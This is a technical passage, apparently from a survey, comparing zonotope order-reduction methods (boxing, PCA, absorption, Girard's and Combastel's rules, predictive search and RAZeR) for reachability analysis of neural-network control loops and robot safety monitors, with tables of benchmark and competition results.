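| Boxing | (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 80 |
| PCA | (1.12, −0.56) and (0.06, 0.12) | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Absorption | (1.1, −0.55) and (0, 0.15) | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Boxing is the only method here for which the computed set diverges, even though it preserves the ranges of the state and the control exactly and has the smallest sum of half-widths (1.70, compared with 1.80 for absorption and 1.86 for PCA). The sum is misleading because the next state depends on the extent of the joint set in the direction (1, 1), and the box extends 1.0 too far in that direction. In general, the extent of the next state in direction d equals the extent of the joint set in direction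 (Aᵀd, Bᵀd). A program can therefore use the gap formula in these directions to compute the loss before accepting a reduction.

PCA does well because the shared generator is by far the longest, so the main axis lies along it, but its result depends on the units. If the control were in units a hundred times smaller, the three generators would be (1, −50), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0), and the next state's half-width under PCA would rise from 0.74 to 0.88. The results for boxing and absorption would not change.

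Absorption is exact in this example because the elimination puts the shared generator and the network error into the basis. If the basis were the shared generator and the disturbance, the half-width would be 0.9. A basis of the network error and the disturbance would lie along the axes, so absorption would give the same result as boxing, a box with a half-width of 1.7.

At higher orders, the error depends on which generators the program keeps. A kept generator retains its link regardless of what happens to the others. If the program boxes a shared generator (a, −0.5a), the half-width of the next state grows by |a|. Boxing the network error or the disturbance adds no width, because each already lies along an axis. Girard's score is 0 for these two and 0.5|a| for the shared generator, so his rule boxes these two first. Combastel's rule ranks generators by length and may box a short shared generator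 to keep a long disturbance.

### Where to reduce

The quadrotor illustrates how much the position in the loop matters:

| Place | Dimension, and generators per box | Link at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Between layers | 64 | Between neurons, and between neurons and state |
| After the network, whole joint set | 15 | Between state and control |
| After the network, only its error generators | 3 | Between the three controls |
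| After the plant step | 12 | Between states, and with a control still in force |

Reducing between layers keeps the later layers fast, but it can lose the control's dependence on the state before the control is computed. A network can compute u = −0.5x from two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), by weighting them with −0.5 and 0.5. For x between −1 and 1, the usual relaxation encloses them by 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β₂ and −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25β₃. The control is then −0.5x plus an error of at most 0.25, and the next state, x + u, has a half-width of 0.75. If the program boxes the hidden layer, each neuron ranges independently from −0.5 to 1. The control then ranges from −0.75 to 0.75 independently of x, and the half-width of the next state grows to 1.75. Boxing doesn't save a generator here, because the state still requires its own.

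After the network, the program has a choice that the other places do not offer. Trapiello and colleagues write the control as

u = c + Gβ + Hη,

where β contains the coefficients of the state and η the new ones from the network's neurons. The new coefficients appear nowhere else in the joint set. A program can therefore treat the columns of H as a separate zonotope among the controls and reduce it there, without changing any generator that the state and the control share.

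If the network has only one output, this reduction is exact. The columns of H are then single numbers, and the program can replace them with one generator whose length is the sum of their absolute values. In the earlier example of a six-state loop, 50 crossing neurons added 2,000 generators over 40 control steps. With a single control, 40 generators describe the same sets. For the quadrotor, a box would replace the 192 new generators at each control step with three. It would lose the dependence between the errors in the three controls but keep the dependence of the controls on the state. No controller in the 2026 competition has more than six outputs, except in a collision-avoidance benchmark that chooses among nine advisories.

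Boxing the whole joint set needs no separation of the coefficients, but it is the operation that made the scalar loop diverge.

Reducing after the plant step is safer, provided the controller is about to read the state again. The old control has already been applied, and the network will compute the new one from the reduced set, so state and control share the new generators. However, the plant step has to process all the unreduced generators. The reduction can still loosen the bounds on the controller's input. Suppose position and velocity share the generator (1, −1), and the controller's output depends on their sum. The sum is zero throughout the original set but ranges from −2 to 2 in its interval hull. The analysis then has to propagate states that never occur through the network, and more neurons may have input ranges that cross zero.

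However, programs often take many plant steps per control step, and a reduction between plant steps can remove the dependence between the state and the control still being applied. Trapiello and colleagues give the example x(1) = −x(0) + u followed by x(2) = −x(1) + u, where u is the same in both steps and x(0) and u each lie in [−1, 1]. The control cancels out, so x(2) equals x(0) and lies in [−1, 1]. If the program drops the dependence of x(1) on u after the first step, it computes [−3, 3] instead.

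A cap on the number of generators does not determine where in the loop reduction happens. With a cap of 60 generators and 50 new ones per control step, a program that checks the cap after every operation will often reduce in the middle of the network, because the new generators appear there. Checking only at the end of each control step avoids this, but the list must be able to exceed the cap during the step.

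Splitting the set is another reason to reduce. To split a zonotope, a program halves one generator and shifts the centre by half that generator's original length in either direction. The two parts overlap in the zonotope of all the other generators. When the running example is split along (5,0), the overlap has an area of 96 out of 276, so much of the work is duplicated. By contrast, the two halves of a parallelogram share only an edge. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, therefore recommend reducing the order before a split and balancing the overlap against the error that reduction adds.

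Reducing before a split can interfere with choosing where to split. Trapiello and colleagues compare each initial generator with its image in the final set and split the one that has grown most. This works only if the intermediate reductions preserve the coefficients of the initial set, even those whose generators have become short. With this rule, the program proved a double-pendulum problem safe in 5.1 seconds after 19 splits, which it had failed to do without splitting.

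### What the tools do

CORA preserves the dependence between the state and the control, using the method from *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022). Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope allows products of coefficients, so it can represent curved dependence. CORA appends the control to the state as an extra variable that stays constant during the control step, and the joint set uses the same coefficients for both. CORA then analyzes the plant using this joint set.

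The products make the lists grow quickly. If a layer receives five generators with shared coefficients and 20 generators for the errors of the previous layer, the quadratic map turns those 20 into 330. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore advise reducing after each layer of a deep network. They also suggest a linear relaxation in some layers, which avoids the products. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers, they used quadratic relaxations in the first two and linear ones in the rest. They do not prescribe an order or any of the reduction methods compared in earlier sections.

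JuliaReach, a Julia toolbox, uses Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe's 2022 method. The method analyses the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the error, and the network with zonotopes. Between the two it uses a zonotope with 2n generators, so the order there is fixed at 2. According to Trapiello and colleagues, the conversion keeps linear dependence among the variables it converts, but the method loses the dependence between the network's input and output. In the scalar loop, this loss would give [−1.5, 1.5].

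NNV, a MATLAB toolbox, represents the network's sets as star sets, zonotope-like sets with linear constraints on the coefficients. It passes nonlinear plants to CORA, so any reduction in the plant analysis depends on CORA's settings. Trapiello and colleagues list NNV among the tools that lose the dependence when they switch representations. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses constrained zonotopes, which are similar to star sets, to compute exact reachable sets for linear plants with a network controller.

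Trapiello and colleagues state their own setting most clearly. Their program keeps at most 200 coefficients in every experiment and reduces after each plant step. For a system with four states, that corresponds to order 50. It ranks the coefficients by their effect on the current set, keeps the largest and replaces the rest. (They describe replacing the surplus by a single new coefficient, which is enough in one dimension. A box in n dimensions needs n.)

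One of their test problems is TORA, in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring. It has four states, a network with three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and a control step of one second. The program took 1.5 seconds to compute 20,000 plant steps of one millisecond each, and it proved the system safe without splitting the initial set. Reductions between control updates could lose the link between the control and the state, but the result suggests that 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the important links on this problem.

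### Competition results

CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax took part in the 2026 competition on neural-network control. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and immrax performs interval and polytope analysis. NNV, which took part in 2025, did not return. The organisers ran all four tools on the same hardware. The table gives the times in seconds for six of the problems, with the number of subsets in brackets where the tool divided the initial set in advance. It omits immrax because that tool assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of holding its output.

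| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 (640) | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | Not verified |

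Splitting the set can make up for a lost link between state and control, because even a program that stores only ranges can compute a separate, narrower range of controls for each small subset. If it divides the interval [−1, 1] of the scalar loop into N equal parts, the next set has a half-width of 0.5 + 1/N instead of 1.5, which is 0.6 for ten parts. But each part still grows by half at every step, so keeping the half-width below 0.1 after ten steps would take nearly 600 parts. With several states, the number of subsets is the product of the numbers of parts for each state. JuliaReach's 240 subsets for TORA come from dividing the four states into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts.

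The table is still weak evidence about dependence, and weaker evidence about reduction. CROWN-Reach combines state and control symbolically, so it keeps the link too, and yet it needed 1,024 subsets and almost an hour for the quadrotor, which CORA verified in 33 seconds. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach succeeded where CORA did not. The tools differ in their network relaxations, plant solvers, splitting and programming languages, and the CORA team tuned its settings separately for each benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues do not list the reduction method or the zonotope order for any of the runs. (JuliaReach's settings "orderT" and "orderQ" are the orders of its Taylor expansions in time and space.)

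No experiment in the competition varies only the reduction, and comparing the results with those of 2025 does not isolate its effect either. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks, and the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before. The main change was in JuliaReach's speed. Its time on TORA fell from 232 to 66 seconds after the developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries.

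Two of the problems the tools struggled with would suit such an experiment. In the first, a controller balances a pole on a cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 control steps in ten seconds. CORA verified it only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative. That would be consistent with accumulating reduction error, but every control step also adds relaxation error from the network.

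The other problem is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, which no tool has solved. Its nonlinear safety condition, to which Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty, cannot fully explain it. CORA's reachable set explodes over time while the simulated trajectories seem stable, and the safety condition does not affect the size of that set. The plant is linear, so linearisation error does not cause the growth. The remaining possible sources are the enclosure of the network, which has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, and the reduction of the generators it adds. Running the same analysis with a much higher order would show how much of the growth comes from reduction.

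### Reductions designed for networks

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues needed a reduction for transformers, because a transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on its input, and enclosing these products adds generators in every layer. Their verifier ranks the generators by ‖g‖₁, keeps a fixed number of the largest and encloses the rest in a box, much as Combastel's rule does with Euclidean length. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, just as the control loop adds u to x. If the verifier reduces the set before it enters the layer, both terms of the sum use the new generators, which preserves the dependence between them. A reduction inside the layer could lose this dependence.

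Müller and colleagues (2023) verified networks that define their output as the fixed point of an iteration. Their program applies the iteration to a zonotope until the new set lies inside an earlier one, which guarantees that the new set contains all the fixed points. Containment is easy to check when the outer set is a parallelotope, so the program first consolidates the generators into n new ones along PCA directions, which also shortens the generator list.

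A later method addresses order reductions that prevent such an iteration from converging. Zhu and colleagues train linear models on data with uncertain entries, using a zonotope to follow gradient descent for all possible data sets at once. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the current weights, and the gradient depends on those same weights, so the update resembles the scalar loop. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the sets keep growing under an ordinary order reduction, even though there is a zonotope that contains all the optimal weights.

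They address this by separating the coefficients that the weights share with the data from those introduced by linearisation and reduction. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, they prove that the iteration has a fixed point when the reduction respects this separation, and they derive a formula for it. The proof relies on the simple form of the gradient in ridge regression, so it does not carry over to a control loop with a ReLU or sigmoid network. The separation does carry over, and corresponds to reducing the columns of H while leaving those of G unchanged.

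## Choosing the method at each step

The programs described so far use one reduction method for the whole analysis. The adaptive algorithm of Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) changes the time step and the order as it runs, but not the method. Balakhnov and colleagues criticized existing methods in 2023 as "not optimized for an iterative application". In two papers from 2026, the program selects a method each time it reduces the set.

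Switching methods between steps can help because each reduction also shapes the set that the next step transforms, so the tightest enclosure now may be the worse one later. Suppose a system rotates the state vector by 45° per step. The current set is the Minkowski sum of a square of half-width 1 standing on a corner and an axis-aligned square of half-width 1.2, and it must be replaced with a single square. The smallest axis-aligned square that encloses it has a half-width of √2 + 1.2 ≈ 2.61. The smallest one standing on a corner has a half-width of 1 + 1.2√2 ≈ 2.70, so the axis-aligned square is tighter. But the next rotation puts the axis-aligned square on a corner, and its bound on each state variable becomes √2 × 2.61 ≈ 3.70. The same rotation lines the other square up with the axes, so its bound on each variable is 2.70, which is exact.

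### Searching over sequences of methods

Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, apply this idea to runtime monitoring, in which a program checks whether a moving robot follows safety rules. The monitor uses a zonotope to represent every state the robot could be in, given the bounded errors of its sensors. New measurements keep adding generators, so the monitor reduces the zonotope whenever its size exceeds a fixed limit.

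The monitor can choose among four methods: Girard's rule, Combastel's rule, PCA and the absorption method of Scott and colleagues. All four enclose the original set, so no sequence of choices can make the monitor miss a violation. A bad sequence only causes more false alarms. At each reduction the program takes three steps:

1. Simulate the next few measurements with different sequences of methods, and once without any reduction.
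2. Compare the zonotope at the end of each sequence with the unreduced one.
3. Apply the first method of the best sequence, then search again at the next reduction.

Engineers call this scheme model predictive control. They normally use it to steer a machine, whereas here it steers the shape of a set.

The comparison in step 2 uses the squared hull error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two interval hulls' half-widths in each coordinate. For example, when absorption reduced the running example from five generators to four, the first half-width grew from 12 to 14 and the second stayed at 9, so the squared hull error is 2² = 4. This measure suits the monitor because its alarm conditions are limits on single coordinates. Boxing never changes the interval hull, so Girard's and Combastel's rules always score 0 right after a reduction. The score can distinguish them only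 after the monitor has processed at least one event with the reduced set.

With four methods, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five choices, and trying them all takes 1,364 simulated steps. A beam search that keeps only the four best partial sequences after each event takes 68. With recorded data, the program already has the future measurements, but on a moving robot it has to predict them by extending the latest readings in a straight line. A wrong prediction can make the set looser but not unsound.

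Even 68 simulated steps are a lot for a small onboard computer, so Krsmanović and colleagues also train a neural network to imitate the search. It has two layers of 32 neurons, takes 15 properties of the current zonotope as input and returns a score for each of the four methods. The search picks the same method most of the time, so the network would learn little from its first choices alone. They therefore train the network to reproduce how the search ranks every pair of methods.

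A network trained this way can fail when its own choices lead to zonotopes unlike those in its training data. To counter this, the authors train three networks on additional runs and choose the method by vote. In a guarded version, a short search chooses the method whenever the three networks disagree. They agreed on 94% of 69,120 choices.

### The robot-arm test

The test uses a simulated robot arm with five joints and a monitor that checks, ten times per second, whether the arm could be inside a forbidden region. The simulated sensor errors include rounding, jitter and faulty calibration. Krsmanović and colleagues ran 20 random movements with seven budgets from 40 to 500. They count a false alarm when the reduced zonotope triggers an alarm and the unreduced one does not, as a share of the events at which the unreduced one gives no alarm. The results for a budget of 150 are:

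| How the monitor chooses | Median squared hull error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Always Combastel | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29.68% |
| Always Girard | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 32.60% |
| Always absorption | 7.6 × 10⁷ | 39.70% |
| Always PCA | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 62.11% |
| Greedy, current decision only | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.96% |
| Beam search, predicted measurements | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.78% |
| Beam search, known measurements | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.76% |
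| One network | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.08% |
| Three networks voting | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.92% |
| Three networks with a guard | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.79% |

At ten events per second, the best fixed method raises about three false alarms per second of safe movement. With the beam search on predicted measurements, the rate falls to about one every six seconds.

Almost all of the improvement comes from being able to switch methods. The greedy version, which scores the four methods for the current decision without simulating later ones, lowers the rate from 29.68% to 1.96%. Looking four events further ahead lowers it by another 0.18 percentage points, and knowing the future exactly lowers it by 0.02 more. The longer search had a smaller hull error than the greedy version in 107 of the 140 combinations of movement and budget, so its advantage is small but fairly consistent.

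The error is a squared length, so reducing it from 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 2,500, reduces the half-widths by a factor of only about 50. The paper describes this gain in precision as several orders of magnitude. The median error also doesn't reflect occasional failures. The single network has a smaller median error than the greedy version but more than twice its false-alarm rate, probably because it does badly on a few movements that it was not prepared for.

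On the Raspberry Pi 5 used for timing, the searches could barely keep up with ten events per second. The networks took only slightly longer than the fixed methods because most of their time goes into the reduction.

### Why the search prefers absorption

Absorption has by far the largest hull error of the four methods when each is used alone. Yet the beam search on predicted measurements chose it for 85.6% of its reductions, compared with 6.7% for Girard's rule, 4.5% for Combastel's and 3.2% for PCA. The other searches and the networks chose it between 84% and 89% of the time.

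Krsmanović and colleagues suggest that absorption works well while the generators are in good shape, and that the other methods keep them that way. In the run they plot, the program uses Girard's rule and PCA at the beginning and occasionally later. The hypothesis fits absorption's weakness with nearly parallel basis vectors, because a program that only absorbs cannot replace a skewed basis. A box adds n perpendicular generators, which can serve as a new basis. The authors add that the generator matrix often stops being invertible in long runs, after which absorption cannot continue.

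In their later paper on RAZeR, Krsmanović and colleagues give some evidence for this. They measure how much absorbing the generators would widen the interval hull, relative to the total size of those generators. While this ratio is low, the search keeps choosing absorption. As shear builds up, the ratio rises until the search switches to boxing, and then the ratio falls again. The ratio predicts the search's choice with an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen step without absorption has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen step with it 85% of the time. The correlation supports the explanation but does not prove it. A more direct test would be to box the set at fixed intervals, absorb at all other steps and see whether the result matches that of the search.

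### RAZeR: a choice for every generator

RAZeR replaces the search with a formula and makes a separate choice for every generator. It appeared a little later than the monitoring paper. Both are preprints co-authored by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, so neither independently confirms the other.

RAZeR needs the matrix M that the next step will apply, which the program obtains when it linearises the dynamics. The cost of boxing a generator g is

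‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁.

The first term is the amount the box around g would add to the sum of the interval hull's half-widths after the next step. The second is the amount g itself would add if the program left it unchanged. Their difference is the support-function gap, summed over the directions given by the rows of M. It is zero when no terms cancel in Mg, for example when M and g have no negative entries.

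For absorption, let G* be the matrix of basis vectors and v the list of coefficients with g = G*v. The cost is

‖|MG*||v|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁.

In the running example, the basis is (4,4) and (5,0), and suppose that the next step rotates the set by 45°. The generator (2,3) then becomes (−1,5)/√2, whose absolute entries sum to 6/√2 ≈ 4.24. The box around (2,3) would contribute (5 + 5)/√2 ≈ 7.07, so boxing costs 2.83. For absorption, (2,3) = 0.75 · (4,4) − 0.2 · (5,0). The rotation turns the basis vectors into (0,8)/√2 and (5,5)/√2, so lengthening them contributes (0.75 × 8 + 0.2 × 10)/√2 ≈ 5.66. Absorption therefore costs 1.41, and RAZeR absorbs this generator. The other two go the other way:

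| Generator | Cost of boxing | Cost of absorption | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 2.83 | 1.41 | Absorption |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1.41 | Boxing |
| (1,−1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | Boxing |

Boxing all three would cost 4.24 and absorbing all three 5.66, while the cheaper option for each costs 2.83 in total.

The program absorbs every generator for which absorption adds less error. If the list is still too long, it applies Girard's rule to the remaining generators, including the lengthened basis vectors. To reduce the example to three generators, it absorbs (2,3), which leaves (7,7), (6,0), (0,1) and (1,−1), and then boxes the last three.

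| Method | Generators | Area | Half-widths after the rotation | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All five | 276 | 6.4 and 13.4 | 19.8 |
| RAZeR | (7,7), (7,0), (0,2) | 308 | 6.4 and 16.3 | 22.6 |
| Girard's rule | (4,4), (8,0), (0,5) | 368 | 9.2 and 14.8 | 24.0 |
| Absorption | (6,6), (8,0), (2,3) | 312 | 6.4 and 17.7 | 24.0 |

Krsmanović and colleagues prove that choosing the option with the smaller error for each generator never gives a larger total error than treating all generators alike. This follows almost immediately because the errors add up. The proof covers one step with a fixed basis and leaves out the final boxing phase, which can undo the benefit. If the example is reduced to two generators, Girard's rule boxes every generator, including the basis vectors that the program has just lengthened. The resulting half-widths are 14 and 9, compared with 12 and 9 for an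 ordinary interval hull.

A monitor has no access to the next matrix, so RAZeR estimates the error from boxing as τ‖g‖₁, where the user chooses τ, and computes the error from absorption as if the set stayed where it is. A larger τ leads to more absorption. In the example, the estimated error from absorption is 2 for all three generators, so τ = 0.5 gives the same choices as the table, and τ = 0.1 leads to no absorption.

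RAZeR can also protect a particular safety limit. If planes bound the safe region, the user can replace M with the matrix of directions perpendicular to those planes. RAZeR then scores each option by how much safety margin it would use up.

### The test on eleven nonlinear systems

Krsmanović and colleagues ran CORA on eleven nonlinear scenarios from the ARCH competition and from earlier work on adaptive reachability. Each method had to keep the zonotope at order 3, 5, 10 or 20, which makes 44 runs per method. A run counts as failed if the computed set explodes.

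| Method | Completed runs, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| RAZeR | 44 |
| Girard's rule | 43 |
| Combastel's rule | 39 |
| PCA | 18 |
| Absorption | 9 |

RAZeR matched or beat the best of the other four methods in 82% of the runs, and took about 10% longer than it on average. The following runs show how much the differences in the size of the final set vary. The scenario abbreviations are the paper's.

| Scenario and order | Girard | Combastel | PCA | Absorption | RAZeR |
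|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROES, 3 | 24.8 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 8.63 |
| ROES, 20 | 3.59 | 8.97 | Failed | Failed | 3.56 |
| LALO-W05, 20 | 0.0605 | 0.124 | Failed | Failed | 0.0418 |
| LORE, 3 | 0.371 | 0.326 | 0.627 | Failed | 0.268 |
| LORE, 20 | 0.267 | 0.276 | 1.81 | Failed | 0.263 |
| GENE, 10 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 187 | 7.01 | 0.108 |
| JET, 3 | Failed | Failed | 0.105 | 0.0276 | 0.159 |
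| JET, 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0738 | 0.0252 | 0.0269 | 0.0319 |

RAZeR is substantially tighter than PCA and absorption on almost all benchmarks, as the paper claims, but the claim holds less well against Girard's rule. On three of the eleven scenarios (BIO, GENE and LOVO), RAZeR and Girard's rule differ by at most 1% at every order. On several others, RAZeR's advantage is large at order 3 and nearly gone at order 20. A user who can use order 20 would therefore gain little from RAZeR on most of these systems, with LALO-W05 as the main exception.

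On JET, RAZeR is behind the best method at every order, and at order 3 its set is almost six times as large as with absorption. On ROBE, its set is about 7.5 times as large as with Combastel's rule at order 3, but the two are within 1% of each other at order 20. The authors attribute both cases to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix. The fixed-threshold results fit this explanation. On JET at order 3, τ = 1 gives 0.0286, close to the best result, so the program should have absorbed more. No single threshold would solve the problem, because τ = 1 doubles the set on LOVO at order 3, from 0.138 to 0.289.

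The threshold version completes fewer runs when it absorbs too much. It completes all 44 for τ up to 0.2, but only 40 for τ = 1, 30 for τ = 5 and 24 for τ = 10.

The authors also adapted their earlier search to these systems. RAZeR was about five times as fast as the greedy search and 100 times as fast as the widest beam search, and matched or beat them in many scenarios. Another variant of RAZeR, which made one choice for the whole zonotope instead of one per generator, was usually looser but much tighter on ROBE.

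The size measure used in these results, the sum of the interval hull's half-widths, slightly favours boxing, which would make RAZeR's lead over Girard's rule look smaller than it is. But RAZeR also chooses its reductions to minimise this sum one step ahead, so the measure may favour RAZeR too. The count of completed runs depends less on the choice of size measure, because an exploded set is useless by any measure.

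### Why PCA does worse over a whole trajectory

These results conflict with the single-set tests. PCA beat boxing on average in Kopetzki and colleagues' tests on random zonotopes, and matched it in Balakhnov and colleagues' tests on the pendulum sets. Xie and Alanwar also favour a rotated frame. Over whole trajectories, however, PCA failed in 26 of 44 runs, while Girard's rule failed in one. PCA also raised twice as many false alarms in the robot-arm test.

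The choice of which generators to replace may partly explain this. Kopetzki and colleagues reduced to order 1, so PCA could align its box with the longest generators. At orders from 3 to 20, the program normally keeps these and boxes only the rest, so PCA can help less. When Girard's rule selects the surplus generators, rotating the box can even loosen the enclosure, as in the running example.

The single-set tests also compare volumes, so they can miss an increase in the range of a single state. For example, the interval hull of the generators (100,1) and (100,0) has half-widths 200 and 1 and an area of 800. The PCA box has the same area, but its frame is tilted by about 0.3°, which doubles the half-width of the second state's range from 1 to 2.

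In a nonlinear system, such an increase leads to further increases, because programs commonly bound the linearisation error over the set's interval hull. A difference too small to notice in a test on a single set can therefore decide whether a run completes. In a simple model, a set of half-width r has half-width 0.95r + 0.1r² after one step, where the second term is the linearisation error. Starting from r = 0.4, the set shrinks towards zero. If a reduction also widens the set by 2% at every step, the half-width is 0.404 after the first step and then grows without limit.

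PCA also computes a new frame for every reduction. If the dynamics have not turned or sheared an old axis-aligned box, boxing it again adds no error, but PCA may add error by enclosing it in a new frame that differs from the last one only because the surplus has changed. If the frame turns by another 10° at each reduction, a square grows by a factor of 1.16 each time and is 19 times too wide after 20 reductions. The risk is greatest when the surplus is nearly round, because small changes then turn the frame a long way. Something like this may explain PCA's erratic results on LORE, where it completed the run at order 3, failed at orders 5 and 10, and completed it again at order 20 with a set almost three times as large as at order 3.

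These explanations are all conjectures, since Krsmanović and colleagues do not trace the causes of the failures. Measuring both the volume and the interval hull after every PCA reduction in a run such as GENE at order 10 would help to tell them apart. PCA can also work well over a trajectory. On JET it was tighter than Girard's rule at every order, and at order 20 it produced the smallest set of all the methods.

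### Applying the costs to a neural controller

Krsmanović and colleagues name neural network verification as a suitable application, but none of their eleven scenarios has a neural controller. The robot-arm test uses neural networks only to select reductions.

The scalar loop x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x suggests that the formula would be useful there. The plant step adds the two coordinates of the joint set, so M is the single row (1, 1). For boxing the shared generator (1, −0.5), the formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the amount by which boxing widened the next state. For boxing the network error (0, 0.1) or the disturbance (0.1, 0), it gives 0. The formula thus reflects the dependence between state and control, which the ranges of the two variables do not show.

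RAZeR as published would not always use this. Its final boxing phase ranks generators by Girard's score instead of by these costs. At order 1 it would box all three generators, so the computed set would diverge as it does with ordinary boxing.

Reducing after the plant step raises a further problem, because the next map then includes the network. The slopes of the network's relaxation depend on which neurons cross, and the program can determine this only after it has reduced the set and passed it through the network. It would therefore have to estimate M, perhaps from the previous control step. If the paper's account of JET and ROBE is correct, a poor estimate of M can make RAZeR several times looser than the best fixed method.
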